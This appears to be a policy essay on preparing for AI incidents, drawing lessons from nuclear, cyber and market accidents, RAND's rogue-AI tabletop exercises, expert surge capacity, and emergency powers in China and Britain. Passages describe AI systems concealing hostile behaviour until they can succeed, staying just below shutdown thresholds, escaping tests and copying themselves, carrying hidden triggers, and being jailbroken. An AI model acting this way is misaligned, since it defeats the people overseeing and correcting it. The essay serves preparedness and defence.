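Splitting uranium atoms leaves radioactive fragments that keep decaying and giving off heat after the reaction stops, and no control can switch this off. Just after a shutdown, the decay heat is about 6% of the reactor's full power. An hour later it is still more than 1%, or tens of megawatts in a reactor of this size. Water has to carry that heat away for days, or the fuel melts.

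The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* describes how the water was lost. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but the control room instruments indicated that it had closed. No instrument measured the water level over the core, so the operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a connected tank. Because that level was high, they thought the system was getting too full and cut back the emergency cooling water. They also switched off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. Each step made some sense if the valve was closed. They took more than two hours to find the leak and shut a backup valve, and about half the core melted.

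The building around the reactor kept in nearly all the radioactive material. The NRC estimates that the two million people in the area received an average dose of about 1 millirem, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny to investigate the Three Mile Island accident. It blamed training, management and the regulator's complacency more than the equipment. It also found that the same kind of valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators had also cut back the emergency water. That reactor was running at low power, and the operators found the leak in time. An engineer at the company that supplied both reactors urged it to send operators new instructions, but the company had not done so when the Three Mile Island accident happened in March 1979.

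### Emergency plans beyond the fence

Emergency plans for nearby residents were also inadequate. Before the accident, the NRC required detailed planning only for a small zone, which at Three Mile Island extended two miles from the plant. Within days of the accident, officials were discussing an evacuation out to 20 miles. The governor advised the few thousand pregnant women and small children within five miles to leave. About 140,000 people left, according to *When have warning shots led to international …*, a study of past disasters that attributes much of the fear to heavy media coverage and conflicting official statements.

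In 1980 the NRC began to require plans for evacuation and sheltering within ten miles of each plant, and for protecting food and water within 50 miles. State and local agencies rehearse these plans with the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Plants now have to report significant events immediately to the NRC, which staffs an operations centre day and night and has at least two inspectors working full time at each plant. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, in December 1979.

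No American accident since Three Mile Island has required a ten-mile evacuation, so only drills have tested the off-site plans. The planning requirement has still had consequences. The Shoreham plant on Long Island was finished but never entered commercial service, largely because county and state officials refused to take part in an evacuation plan they considered unworkable. That was expensive, but it is what a rule meant to expose plans that would not work should do.

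The industry body's influence is easier to see, since plant operators worldwide copied it after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. The lesson about decay heat did not prevent more meltdowns. When an earthquake struck Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down automatically, but the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

The accident also hurt the industry. CNAS (2025) reports that nearly two-thirds of Americans opposed building more nuclear plants by 1984, and cites an analysis linking Three Mile Island to a 72% decline in reactor construction worldwide. American orders had already collapsed in the 1970s, so the accident was probably not the only cause of the decline. AI companies nevertheless have a commercial reason to take small accidents seriously.

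### The Morris worm

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself between computers. He meant it to spread quietly. It checked whether a machine already had a copy, but an administrator could have faked the answer, so Morris made the program install itself anyway one time in seven. That was far too often, and copies piled up until machines stalled. A friend posted anonymous instructions for stopping it, but they arrived too late to help because the network was clogged.

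GAO (1989), the audit office of the US Congress, reconstructed the response. The first reports came at 9 p.m., and by early morning the worm had infected thousands of computers. The usual figure of 6,000, a tenth of the Internet at the time, seems to be an extrapolation from one university. A Harvard researcher who asked users across the network estimated between 1,000 and 3,000. Estimates of the cost ranged from $100,000 to $10 million, mostly in lost working time.

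University experts did most of the work to stop the worm. They reverse-engineered it, and by late on the second day a group at Berkeley had posted fixes for both software flaws it used. Most sites were free of it by Friday evening, two days after it appeared. People detected the worm quickly because it noticeably slowed their machines.

Coordination was much worse. Users who found the worm did not know whom to tell, and nobody had a plan, so people telephoned and sent faxes. Many sites disconnected from the Internet, which protected them but made it harder to receive the repairs that Berkeley was distributing over the same network. The nuclear laboratory at Los Alamos received conflicting advice and had no specialist who could tell which repair was reliable. Almost a month later, some sites had reportedly still not reconnected.

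In mid-November, about two weeks after the worm, the Defense Department's research agency set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University. It had five staff and more than 100 specialists on call, an early example of surge capacity. CERT could recommend action but not order it. Two other agencies prepared backup channels in case email failed again.

The idea spread, and most countries now have a national team. The first teams coordinated poorly during another worm in 1989, so they formed an international association in 1990. But a response team cannot help much if nobody installs the fixes. Later in 1988, intruders entered several sites through a different flaw, which Berkeley had already fixed in October. Some other suppliers had not issued their own fix, and some sites had not installed the fix they had.

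Speed is a harder problem, because a team of people cannot convene in time to stop an event that unfolds in minutes. They can only clean up afterward and explain what happened. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the Internet within about ten minutes, although a patch had been available for six months.

### Five seconds in Chicago

Stock exchanges had a partial answer to that problem. On 6 May 2010 an investment firm began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the firm used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume rises in a panic, so this rule was a poor way to limit the selling. As other traders passed contracts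 back and forth faster, the program sold faster too.

The fast automated traders and other middlemen had far too little capacity to absorb the sale. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, but Kirilenko and colleagues found that these middlemen's combined holdings never exceeded 6,000. By 2:45 p.m. in New York, standing orders to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning. The Dow Jones index was down about 9% at its lowest.

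The Chicago exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds because it calculated that a chain of sell orders was about to move the price by more than six index points. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. Buy orders apparently returned in that time, although five seconds is too short for most people to decide anything. An auction then set a new price. The price stabilised and had nearly recovered by 3:08 p.m.

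The pause covered only that contract, and many individual shares and funds kept falling. More than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the market-wide circuit breakers, which dated from the 1987 crash, were not triggered.

In June 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved a five-minute trading halt for any share whose price moved 10% within five minutes (CNN Money, *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'*, 2010). Exchanges later replaced this with price bands. Exchanges reject trades outside a share's band and pause trading in the share if its price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds.

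### How the circuit breakers performed

The bands performed worst on 24 August 2015. Prices fell sharply at the opening, and many shares on the New York Stock Exchange started trading late. Traders value a fund by the shares it holds, so they could not price many funds with confidence. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports 1,278 trading halts, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that trade like shares.

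Trading in one fund paused 11 times, according to the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). The study also compared three funds that track the S&P 500. Two traded close to the futures price, but the third halted twice and traded at prices far from the others. Part of the trouble was that trading could resume after a pause before the exchanges had published new price bands, so the price could hit another limit. A later rule change, described in a 2017 Federal Register notice, keeps a pause in force until a share's main exchange has reopened trading in it. A commentator in Markets Media expected this to reduce repeat pauses.

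The market-wide breaker had the opposite fault that morning. It was set to stop all trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 fell 7%. The largest fund tracking the index fell 7.8%, but the official index fell only 5.2%, so the breaker did not trip. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints the SEC staff's summary, explains that the index still used Friday's closing prices for shares that had not yet opened. As at Three Mile Island, the people and machines responsible for safety depended on a misleading measurement.

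China fared worse with the breaker it introduced on 4 January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. Prices hit both limits on the first day. On 7 January they hit both within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening. In this case the hazard did adapt to the response, because investors knew the rule. When they saw the market approaching a limit, they sold at once because they might soon be unable to. The two limits were also so close together that the first halt served mainly as a warning that the second was near.

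The American circuit breaker has worked better since. It stopped trading four times in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, and trading resumed each time. The market still closed 12% down on 16 March. A pause helps most when the trading itself is causing the fall, but in March 2020 investors had bad news to react to.

### What AI planners could borrow

Gruetzemacher compares circuit breakers for AI to market halts and emergency reactor shutdowns, and describes them as measures designed for a quick reset. The Chicago exchange did reset quickly, resuming trading after five seconds, but the damaged reactor never ran again.

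Stopping an AI agent is probably closer to stopping a reactor. Ending its runs does not cancel the passwords it has stolen or undo its changes to other people's software. Someone has to be ready to do that work, just as someone has to keep cooling the core after a reactor shuts down. An automatic stop also needs a reliable measurement to trigger it, preferably one that the AI system cannot alter. If the system knows the limit, it may stay just below it or act before the stop takes effect. The halts of August 2015 suggest that if many companies' agents depend on one another, stopping some of them could leave the rest without information they need.

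CERT seems the easiest of these institutions to copy, but it could rely on advice alone because each site owned its computers and could disconnect or repair them. Only the developer can stop a closed AI model, and outsiders often cannot study it. A shared AI response team would therefore need standing agreements with developers or legal powers over them.

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes the second approach. Developers would have to notify a government agency of an incident within 24 hours so that the agency could coordinate containment. Before releasing a model, a developer would explain in writing why it believed the model posed no unacceptable threat to national security, and anything that weakened one of those reasons would count as an incident. A similar rule for reactors would probably have covered the stuck valve at Davis-Besse,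 even though it had harmed nobody. A 24-hour deadline is slow for software, but much shorter than the delays of summer 2026.

Off-site planning is the hardest to transfer because an AI system has no ten-mile zone and could harm anyone whose computers it can reach. A hospital or power company can still plan how to operate without its usual cloud services and whom to call. The Future Society's *AI security policy* notes that California, New York and the European Union now require reports of AI incidents, but that "reporting is not response". According to the organisation, no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Its *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) concludes that response capacity "exists on paper only".

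*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that researchers who study nuclear safety rules are fairly optimistic about adapting them to AI. Their optimism seems justified for drills, resident inspectors and early reporting, none of which depends on reactor physics.

### Waiting for an accident

Many researchers expect that governments will accept costly AI rules only after a harmful incident or a near miss, according to *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026). The three accidents offer some support, since the wider evacuation zones, CERT and the trading halts for single shares all followed within about two years, two of them within weeks.

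But important parts of the response existed beforehand. The Chicago exchange had installed its five-second pause before the flash crash. The reactor had a containment building, and the NRC had received authority for its resident inspectors in 1977. *When have warning shots led to international …* finds the same pattern in international agreements. Countries concluded two treaties within five months of Chernobyl because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and the standing to draft them. When scientists discovered the ozone hole in 1985, the United Nations had a framework for negotiation and the chemical company DuPont had developed substitutes for the harmful gases. The study covers only a few well-known cases, so it cannot show how often accidents lead to no change, but it suggests that an accident mainly speeds up the adoption of measures people have already prepared.

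*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that an AI accident would achieve even that. It models a race between two developers in which a disaster would harm both equally, whoever caused it. If an accident convinces them that disasters are worse than they thought, the extra harm they expect is the same whether they lead or follow, so being first is as attractive as before. A developer that believes its own system is safer than its rival's may even speed up. This result assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and the paper accepts that an accident severe enough to bring in new liability rules would change the race. OpenAI's training pauses in 2026 also suggest that a developer may slow down after an accident, at least for a while.

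*Warning shots for AI existential risk*, whose authors want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI, concludes that it is quite plausible that no accident will produce an adequate response. They think the event would have to be sudden and surprising, be blamed on AI, and turn people against further development. A pandemic that someone caused with AI's help might not meet these conditions, because investigators may never prove that AI was involved, and governments might want more AI to fight the disease. The conditions are demanding because the authors want an accident to bring about a halt. Setting up a response team requires far less, and the Morris worm led to CERT without turning people against the Internet.

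People may also ignore the early warnings. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* describes attacks between December 2025 and February 2026 in which someone used Claude and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies and steal hundreds of millions of records. Policymakers hardly reacted. The essay suggests that the incidents of summer 2026 attracted more attention partly because the AI companies themselves said they were important. If so, a developer that plays down an accident can delay others in learning from it, much as the reactor supplier did after Davis-Besse.

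The three accidents stayed small for different reasons, only some of them planned. Engineers had designed Three Mile Island's containment building for a severe accident, and the Chicago exchange had designed its trading pause for a cascade of orders. The Morris worm did no lasting damage because its author had not written it to do any. Experts told GAO that a slightly different version could have erased files, or changed them for weeks before anyone noticed.

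The first AI accidents have also been small. More small accidents are likely from misuse and from agents that break out of badly built tests, and institutions can learn from them. There is much less reason to expect that loss of control in the strict sense, where a system works against its operators, will first happen on a small scale. Such a system may wait until it is likely to succeed, so the first failures people see may come from systems that are not skilled enough to conceal their behavior.

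## RAND's rehearsals of a rogue AI crisis

Institutions cannot count on a small accident to teach them about loss of control of AI, so RAND has had people rehearse their response to a major one. In its Robot Insurgency exercise, officials and analysts play the US president's senior security advisers during a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controls. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the exercise over two months, starting in spring 2025.

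It belongs to a series about artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that could match people at every intellectual task. The designers doubt that governments will settle policy on such systems in advance and expect it to develop through one crisis after another. Rich Girven, writing about the series for RAND, says it aims for preparedness rather than prediction.

### Two turns, one week apart

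Each run lasts two hours and requires no preparation. The players form the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, an expert briefs the players, and notetakers record what they say. Each player speaks for a department but does not have to imitate any real holder of the post.

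In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence agencies report similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The players have to recommend a response and suggest how to prevent another attack.

The second turn takes place a week later. Investigators have confirmed that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories. They do not communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

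### Why everything waited on attribution

In all four runs the players discussed who was most likely to have launched the attack, because their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they thought the attack was an act of war and the United States would have to respond forcefully and prevent China from moving elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they thought the United States would need China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further.

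The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilise against China around Taiwan while asking it for close cooperation on network security. A wrong guess would also be hard to undo. Officials who mistook a rogue AI for a Chinese attack might start a war with the country whose help they most needed, while the opposite mistake might lead them to share details of their defences with China. Waiting for evidence would avoid both mistakes but give either attacker more time.

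The players also feared further attacks, and said that not knowing what was coming would push them towards more aggressive responses and more disruptive precautions. A committee that does not know the cause may therefore be more inclined to act drastically when it is most likely to choose the wrong target.

A real case may involve more than one of the three suspects. The players asked for ways to find out who built an agent and, separately, whether anyone meant it to attack. An agent that escaped from a Chinese company's test, for example, would be both Chinese and rogue. The technical evidence would point to China, but the sensible response would be to cooperate with it.

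Criminals also make it harder to tell whether a government is behind an attack. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes a campaign against South Korean financial firms in which a hacker from China allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal bank customers' data. The hacker then asked Claude Code, an American product, to help find places to sell it. Neither the hacker's location nor the choice of models shows that a government was involved.

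RAND's players received the answer after a week of game time. In July 2026, OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days, even though both were willing to talk. A government asking a hostile state for the same information would probably wait longer.

### What the players could do, and what they lacked

The players found some no-regret measures. They could strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. But isolating a data centre also cuts off everyone who relies on it, and the players said they could not estimate the wider social and economic effects of their emergency measures. Strengthening defences would probably take too long if it began only during a crisis.

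Every group wanted to shut down infected machines and doubted that the government could do so selectively. The players did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. Companies own the equipment, and many of the robots may come from abroad. Some players suggested physical off-switches, but two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights.

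The players also wanted experts who could quickly analyse an AI model, trace its owner and develop countermeasures. They were unsure whether these experts should work for the government or come from AI companies under some arrangement. Other requests included:

- ways to deter states from exploiting the crisis
- backups for finance, food and health care
- some means of attacking the agents, with ideas ranging from isolating one data centre to electromagnetic pulse weapons
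- a back channel to China for discussing rogue AI

The back channel follows most directly from the attribution problem. The players wanted it in case of a rogue AI, but it would also be useful in the other cases, because even countries on the brink of war benefit from being able to talk. It therefore looks like an inexpensive measure that is worth taking in any of these cases.

The players lacked written plans for international cooperation, targeted shutdowns, continued AI research during an attack, rules of engagement for an AI opponent, and messages to the public. The two groups that discussed public messaging could not agree on what to tell people. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

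At least some players in every group wanted AI to help defend networks, but defensive AI needs working data centres, and one of the first things players wanted to do was isolate them. All four groups also proposed responses that required large-scale coordination with companies and allies, but only one group pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and internet systems needed to arrange it.

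### How far to trust the results

Four runs with about 50 players are a small sample. By RAND's count, seven of the players were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of officials. The third had one government staff member and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Much of the evidence about what a president's advisers would want therefore comes from people who have never held such a job. RAND also changed the scenario slightly between runs.

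The design of the exercise favoured some of its findings. The first turn hid the attacker's identity and asked the players how to deal with that uncertainty, so it is unsurprising that they found attribution important. The conflict between the possible responses is more informative, because hiding the attacker's identity does not by itself make the responses incompatible.

The scenario also assumes the AI has already spread around the world. Many players said an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. If the second turn had begun with one agent on a few rented servers, the players might have asked for better monitoring before considering electromagnetic pulse weapons.

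None of the runs tested whether a plan would have helped. Players named things they wished they had, but nobody compared the decisions of groups with and without a plan. Smith and colleagues suggest that future players might receive the ability to attribute the attack quickly, or a ready-made plan to criticise. Either change would be more informative than repeating the same game. For now, the exercise is a good source of questions that officials would ask in a crisis, but it provides only weak evidence about which preparations would work.

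The committee in the game may not run the real response. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 survey of federal offices, found that President Trump's executive order on AI that month gave no role to the National Security Council and a leading role to the Treasury, which had hardly been involved in AI policy six months earlier. The order against Fable 5 also went through no formal review across departments. RAND recruited its outside players from universities and think tanks, so AI companies were missing from the exercise too, but the players kept concluding that they needed the companies' help.

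RAND has since broadened the series. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants, who faced a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) draws on 26 games about economic disruption.

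Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France have also taken part in exercises. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how they played cabinet members in groups of 15 to 20. In the scenario, criminals were exploiting a frontier model that the players' own government had backed, so shutting it down would also have been politically damaging. In *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that members of Congress in Washington weighed responses to simulated Chinese cyberattacks during a war game about Taiwan. More officials have now thought about such a crisis, but attendance alone may not prepare a government, as Britain's well-attended pandemic exercises suggest.

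### Finding experts within days

The rapid analysis that RAND's players wanted depends on people who understand AI models. In 2025 the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Cambridge ERA and the Institute for Law & AI examined whether the US government could bring in such people during an emergency. Their report, *Building AI Surge Capacity* by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, concludes that the government has too few specialists of its own and no way to recruit others in time.

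The report describes seven crises that could plausibly occur within two to five years. Experts helped choose them to illustrate how varied the work would be.

| Crisis | Main task for AI experts |
|---|---|
| A public model works out secret details of US spy satellite coverage from open sources | Find out what it revealed and whether other models can do the same |
| A military warning system bypasses a required check by two human analysts | Establish whether the cause is an attack, a fault or misaligned goals |
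| A hostile state has planted a hidden trigger in an AI system used in critical infrastructure | Find the trigger while the infrastructure keeps running |
| An American espionage agent escapes from a test and copies itself | Learn to recognise the copies and help cut off their computing power |
| Hackers steal and publish a model with strong biological design abilities | Assess the danger and help protect other developers' models |
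| A jailbroken model helps someone create and release a new pathogen | Trace the AI tools involved and strengthen their safeguards |
| A drug company's agent designs a poison and seeks people to put it in a reservoir | Shut the agent down and look for other threats in progress |

The espionage case reverses the problem that RAND's players faced, because Chinese officials would have to decide whether America had attacked them. The agent's makers designed it to be hard to trace to the United States, and it seems to be seeking computing power in Russia and China. Chinese officials would find it hard to believe the truth, that the agent was American but had escaped by accident.

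Most people with the necessary skills work outside government. O'Brien and colleagues think the government could not afford to keep hundreds of them permanently at competitive salaries, and that the most current knowledge is in the companies and laboratories. But even the fastest routes into federal service usually take three to six months. One route excludes employees of for-profit companies. Another prohibits outside experts from doing work that regular staff already do. A third allows more kinds of work but gives the government no way to share the cost of an expert's salary with their employer.

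Security clearances add to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest levels can take more than a year. Only US citizens can obtain the clearances this work often requires, which excludes a significant share of AI experts in America. Past drug use can disqualify others. Many candidates also own shares or options in AI companies, and few would want to sell them for a few weeks of public service. Employers may also be reluctant to lend staff, because a company hit by the same crisis will need its best people.

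The report recommends six remedies:

- listing the experts that agencies already employ
- creating a national reserve corps
- signing contracts in advance that the government can activate immediately
- opening a new hiring route for company staff
- speeding up clearances
- training the people who do the hiring

Only the reserve corps might be enough on its own. Its members would be vetted beforehand, train together and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Most of the waiting would then happen before a crisis, when it does little harm.

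### A reserve that is still a draft

The government has adopted the idea but made little visible progress. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, dated 5 June 2026, President Trump gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to start creating an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts. As Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement* pointed out, the memorandum did not explain how the reserve would work. Its published text also defines "AI incident response" but does not use the term again or put anyone in charge of it.

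The 120 days ended on 3 October. On 1 December the personnel office published a draft recruitment page by mistake and soon removed it, according to *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency* (Wolfram, 2026), which relays reporting by The Washington Sun. Reservists would keep their usual jobs and advise the Defense Department in emergencies. Applicants would need US citizenship and an existing security clearance. That requirement avoids the long wait for a clearance but excludes many of the people O'Brien and colleagues hoped to reach.

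Officials said that reservists would never advise on matters connected to their own employers. The rule is reasonable, but it would exclude the people who know the model involved best. If OpenAI's agents had caused a national emergency in July, the reserve would have had to send people from universities or OpenAI's competitors, which have an interest in who is blamed. OpenAI's staff could still help on the company's behalf, so the government would need an agreement with each developer as well as a reserve.

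A reserve also needs capable officials to call on it. Loren DeJonge Schulman, of the Federation of American Scientists, called outside advisers a "band aid" if agencies lack skilled staff of their own. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that Tech Force, a federal programme that hires engineers for two-year terms, had brought in about 500 by mid-November. The cybersecurity agency CISA, however, lost about a third of its staff in the year to June. Horizon started a fellowship to place experts in federal offices quickly. Such programmes are useful, but none can supply a team of cleared specialists within a week.

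### Preparing for harm and preparing for anger

AI companies are making their own plans. Curi reported in October 2026 that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut people off from banks, the internet or even power and water. Many people in the industry expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI confirmed that it runs exercises on a range of scenarios but said it does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

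The planning Curi describes is largely about the political reaction. Executives expected a public revolt and assumed Democrats would move quickly to shut AI down after the November elections. So they concentrated on educating members of Congress. They saw no chance of passing regulation before such an event, but wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to afterwards.

A plan for public anger deals with hearings, legislation and the company's survival, whereas a containment plan states who can stop a model at any hour, how a victim reaches that person, and which services must keep running. OpenAI's new rules for pausing tests are an example of containment planning. A company may well need both kinds of plan, and Curi's account does not show that the companies neglect containment. But a plan for public anger is no evidence of a containment plan, so a politician who hears that the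 industry is preparing for a disaster should ask which kind is meant.

Educating Congress beforehand has some value, but legislators in a hurry may adopt the companies' draft if no one else has one ready. Governments and independent researchers therefore need their own proposals.

The two kinds of plan can also conflict. RAND's players needed to know quickly who had caused the attack, and in a real crisis only the developer may have the records needed to find out. Those records would also show that the developer was to blame. A company that worries mainly about public anger therefore has a reason to check everything with its lawyers before warning the government, which may meanwhile be preparing to retaliate against another country. Requiring developers to give governments a provisional warning within hours, with some assurance that the warning itself will not count as an admission of fault,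 would reduce that conflict.

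## Emergency plans and shutdown powers in China, Britain and the United States

A developer's warning helps only if a public body has to receive it and has the power to act on it. China has a national emergency system with wide powers and has begun to include AI in it. Britain also has a long-established emergency system, but no AI law. In the United States, several states have passed laws requiring developers to report incidents, but a dedicated power to order a shutdown has only been proposed. This is partly why the US government had to use export controls to stop Fable 5 in June.

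### AI in China's emergency system

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and threats to network data as dangers that require "mass monitoring and prevention". In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) read this as a sign that the authorities are considering catastrophes as well as faulty software. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership, that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI.

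The plan adds AI to a system that officials already use for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. China's Emergency Response Law divides their work into four stages: preventing and preparing for emergencies, watching for warning signs, responding, and rebuilding. In an AI emergency, officials would already have a chain of command, even if they knew little about the model involved.

TC260, a national standards committee, has begun to add detail in two non-binding guidance documents, both updated in September 2025. The AI Safety Governance Framework, written with China's national computer emergency response team, covers weapons of mass destruction and now names preventing loss of control as a principle. A set of emergency guidelines for generative AI services sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and describes what a provider should do at each of the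 four stages. It also recommends automatic monitoring of user inputs and model outputs.

Since August 2023, China's binding rules have required the providers of many public AI services to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Providers must show, among other things, that a model upholds "core socialist values". Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's measures mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and that preparation for catastrophes remains underdeveloped.

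They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks and to make every frontier developer maintain a "frontier safety policy". In this policy, a developer states in advance which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds one. Many Western companies have written one voluntarily, but Chinese companies have published little. One survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had released results from their risk evaluations. None of the three Chinese companies that promised a safety framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul has published one, but neither have several other signatories. Companies can also change voluntary policies, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

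Zhang and colleagues' proposal is mostly about prevention. For emergencies, they suggest that developers suspend access to a dangerous model, that cloud companies cut off its computing power and that outside experts be vetted beforehand. They also suggest that officials and cloud companies watch data centres for copies of a runaway AI. Someone still has to turn these suggestions into procedures, which would matter more in an emergency than a published safety policy.

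China had a small test of its system in early 2026, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments. The national response team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important business data. Central regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The episode shows that the authorities can act quickly without first proving that a catastrophe is likely. But people had chosen to install OpenClaw and could remove it, so the episode is weak evidence of how the authorities would handle an agent that resists removal.

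Wide powers also do not guarantee early warning. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built a national system for reporting diseases, yet in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new pneumonia. An engineer or provincial official who expects punishment may wait too long to report a runaway model. Zhang and colleagues recommend "blameless" investigations, which look for failures without seeking to punish anyone. These might do more to shorten China's detection lag than further powers to give orders.

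### Britain's two lists of risks

In February 2026 the government was asked in a parliamentary question whether the next National Risk Register would include AI loss of control. In the Cabinet Office's written answer, *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026) said that the technology department's AI risk register already included such scenarios. The 2025 National Risk Register mentioned AI as a "chronic risk".

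The difference affects who has to prepare. The National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), a lead department is responsible for each risk in the assessment, estimates its likelihood and impact over the next two to five years, and describes a reasonable worst case for planners to use. A separate document, the UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), covers 26 medium- to long-term risks, which the Cabinet Office describes as threats that "gradually undermine" the economy, security and way of life.

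That description fits a gradual, passive loss of control, but not an agent that escapes over a weekend. An entry in the technology department's register may help that department, but it does not give hospitals or power companies a scenario to rehearse.

The UK government published its *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026, the day after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents. Defence Online (2026) reported that the register added seven risks, including several cyber threats and interference in the democratic process. The Cabinet Office's accompanying progress report still discussed AI under "longer term challenges", and its paragraph on AI mentioned jobs, cyberattacks and deepfakes but not loss of control. The classified assessment may contain more. Britain's security services have thought about loss of control. The House of Lords Library quotes the head of MI5, Sir Ken McCallum, who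 said in October 2025 that the service needed to consider autonomous AI systems that "may evade human oversight and control".

### What British ministers can order

Britain regulates AI through existing laws, such as those on data protection and product safety. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful developers, but by January 2026 the government had published no bill. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, told a committee in December 2025 that she was considering specific areas where the government might need to act, rather than one large bill.

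The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has argued that this leaves ministers without the powers they would need in a crisis. Its September 2025 report, summarised in Nathan Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* for the law firm Burges Salmon, describes the present reliance on companies' voluntary promises as "imperfect and fragile". The centre wants ministers to be able to demand information from AI companies, tell them what to do and restrict access to a model during a crisis. It also wants companies to have to report serious incidents. Its plan follows Britain's approach to biological security and includes regular exercises with the leading AI companies.

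Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004 allows the British government to make emergency regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can. It must be satisfied that an emergency threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security, that the regulations are needed urgently and that existing law may not be enough. A widespread attack on communications or the power supply would probably qualify. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers put them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case.

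The centre is still right about the early stages of an emergency, when intervention is easiest. No government used these powers even during COVID-19, and a minister would hesitate to use them just to ask a company about its model's recent behaviour. British law also has limited reach over developers based in California. The government is consulting before a review of the Act, and the review could add a smaller power for such cases. Requiring companies to answer urgent requests for information within hours would give officials facts before they had to decide whether to declare an emergency.

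Someone must also take charge of the response. In 2025 the British government combined its long-term resilience staff and its crisis unit in the COBR Directorate, named after the room where ministers meet in emergencies. But the government still relies on a lead department for each risk, an arrangement Hallett wanted to end for emergencies affecting the whole country. The technology department would know the most about a runaway model, but it would know much less about how to keep hospitals open while responders disconnected networks.

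### Reporting laws in American states

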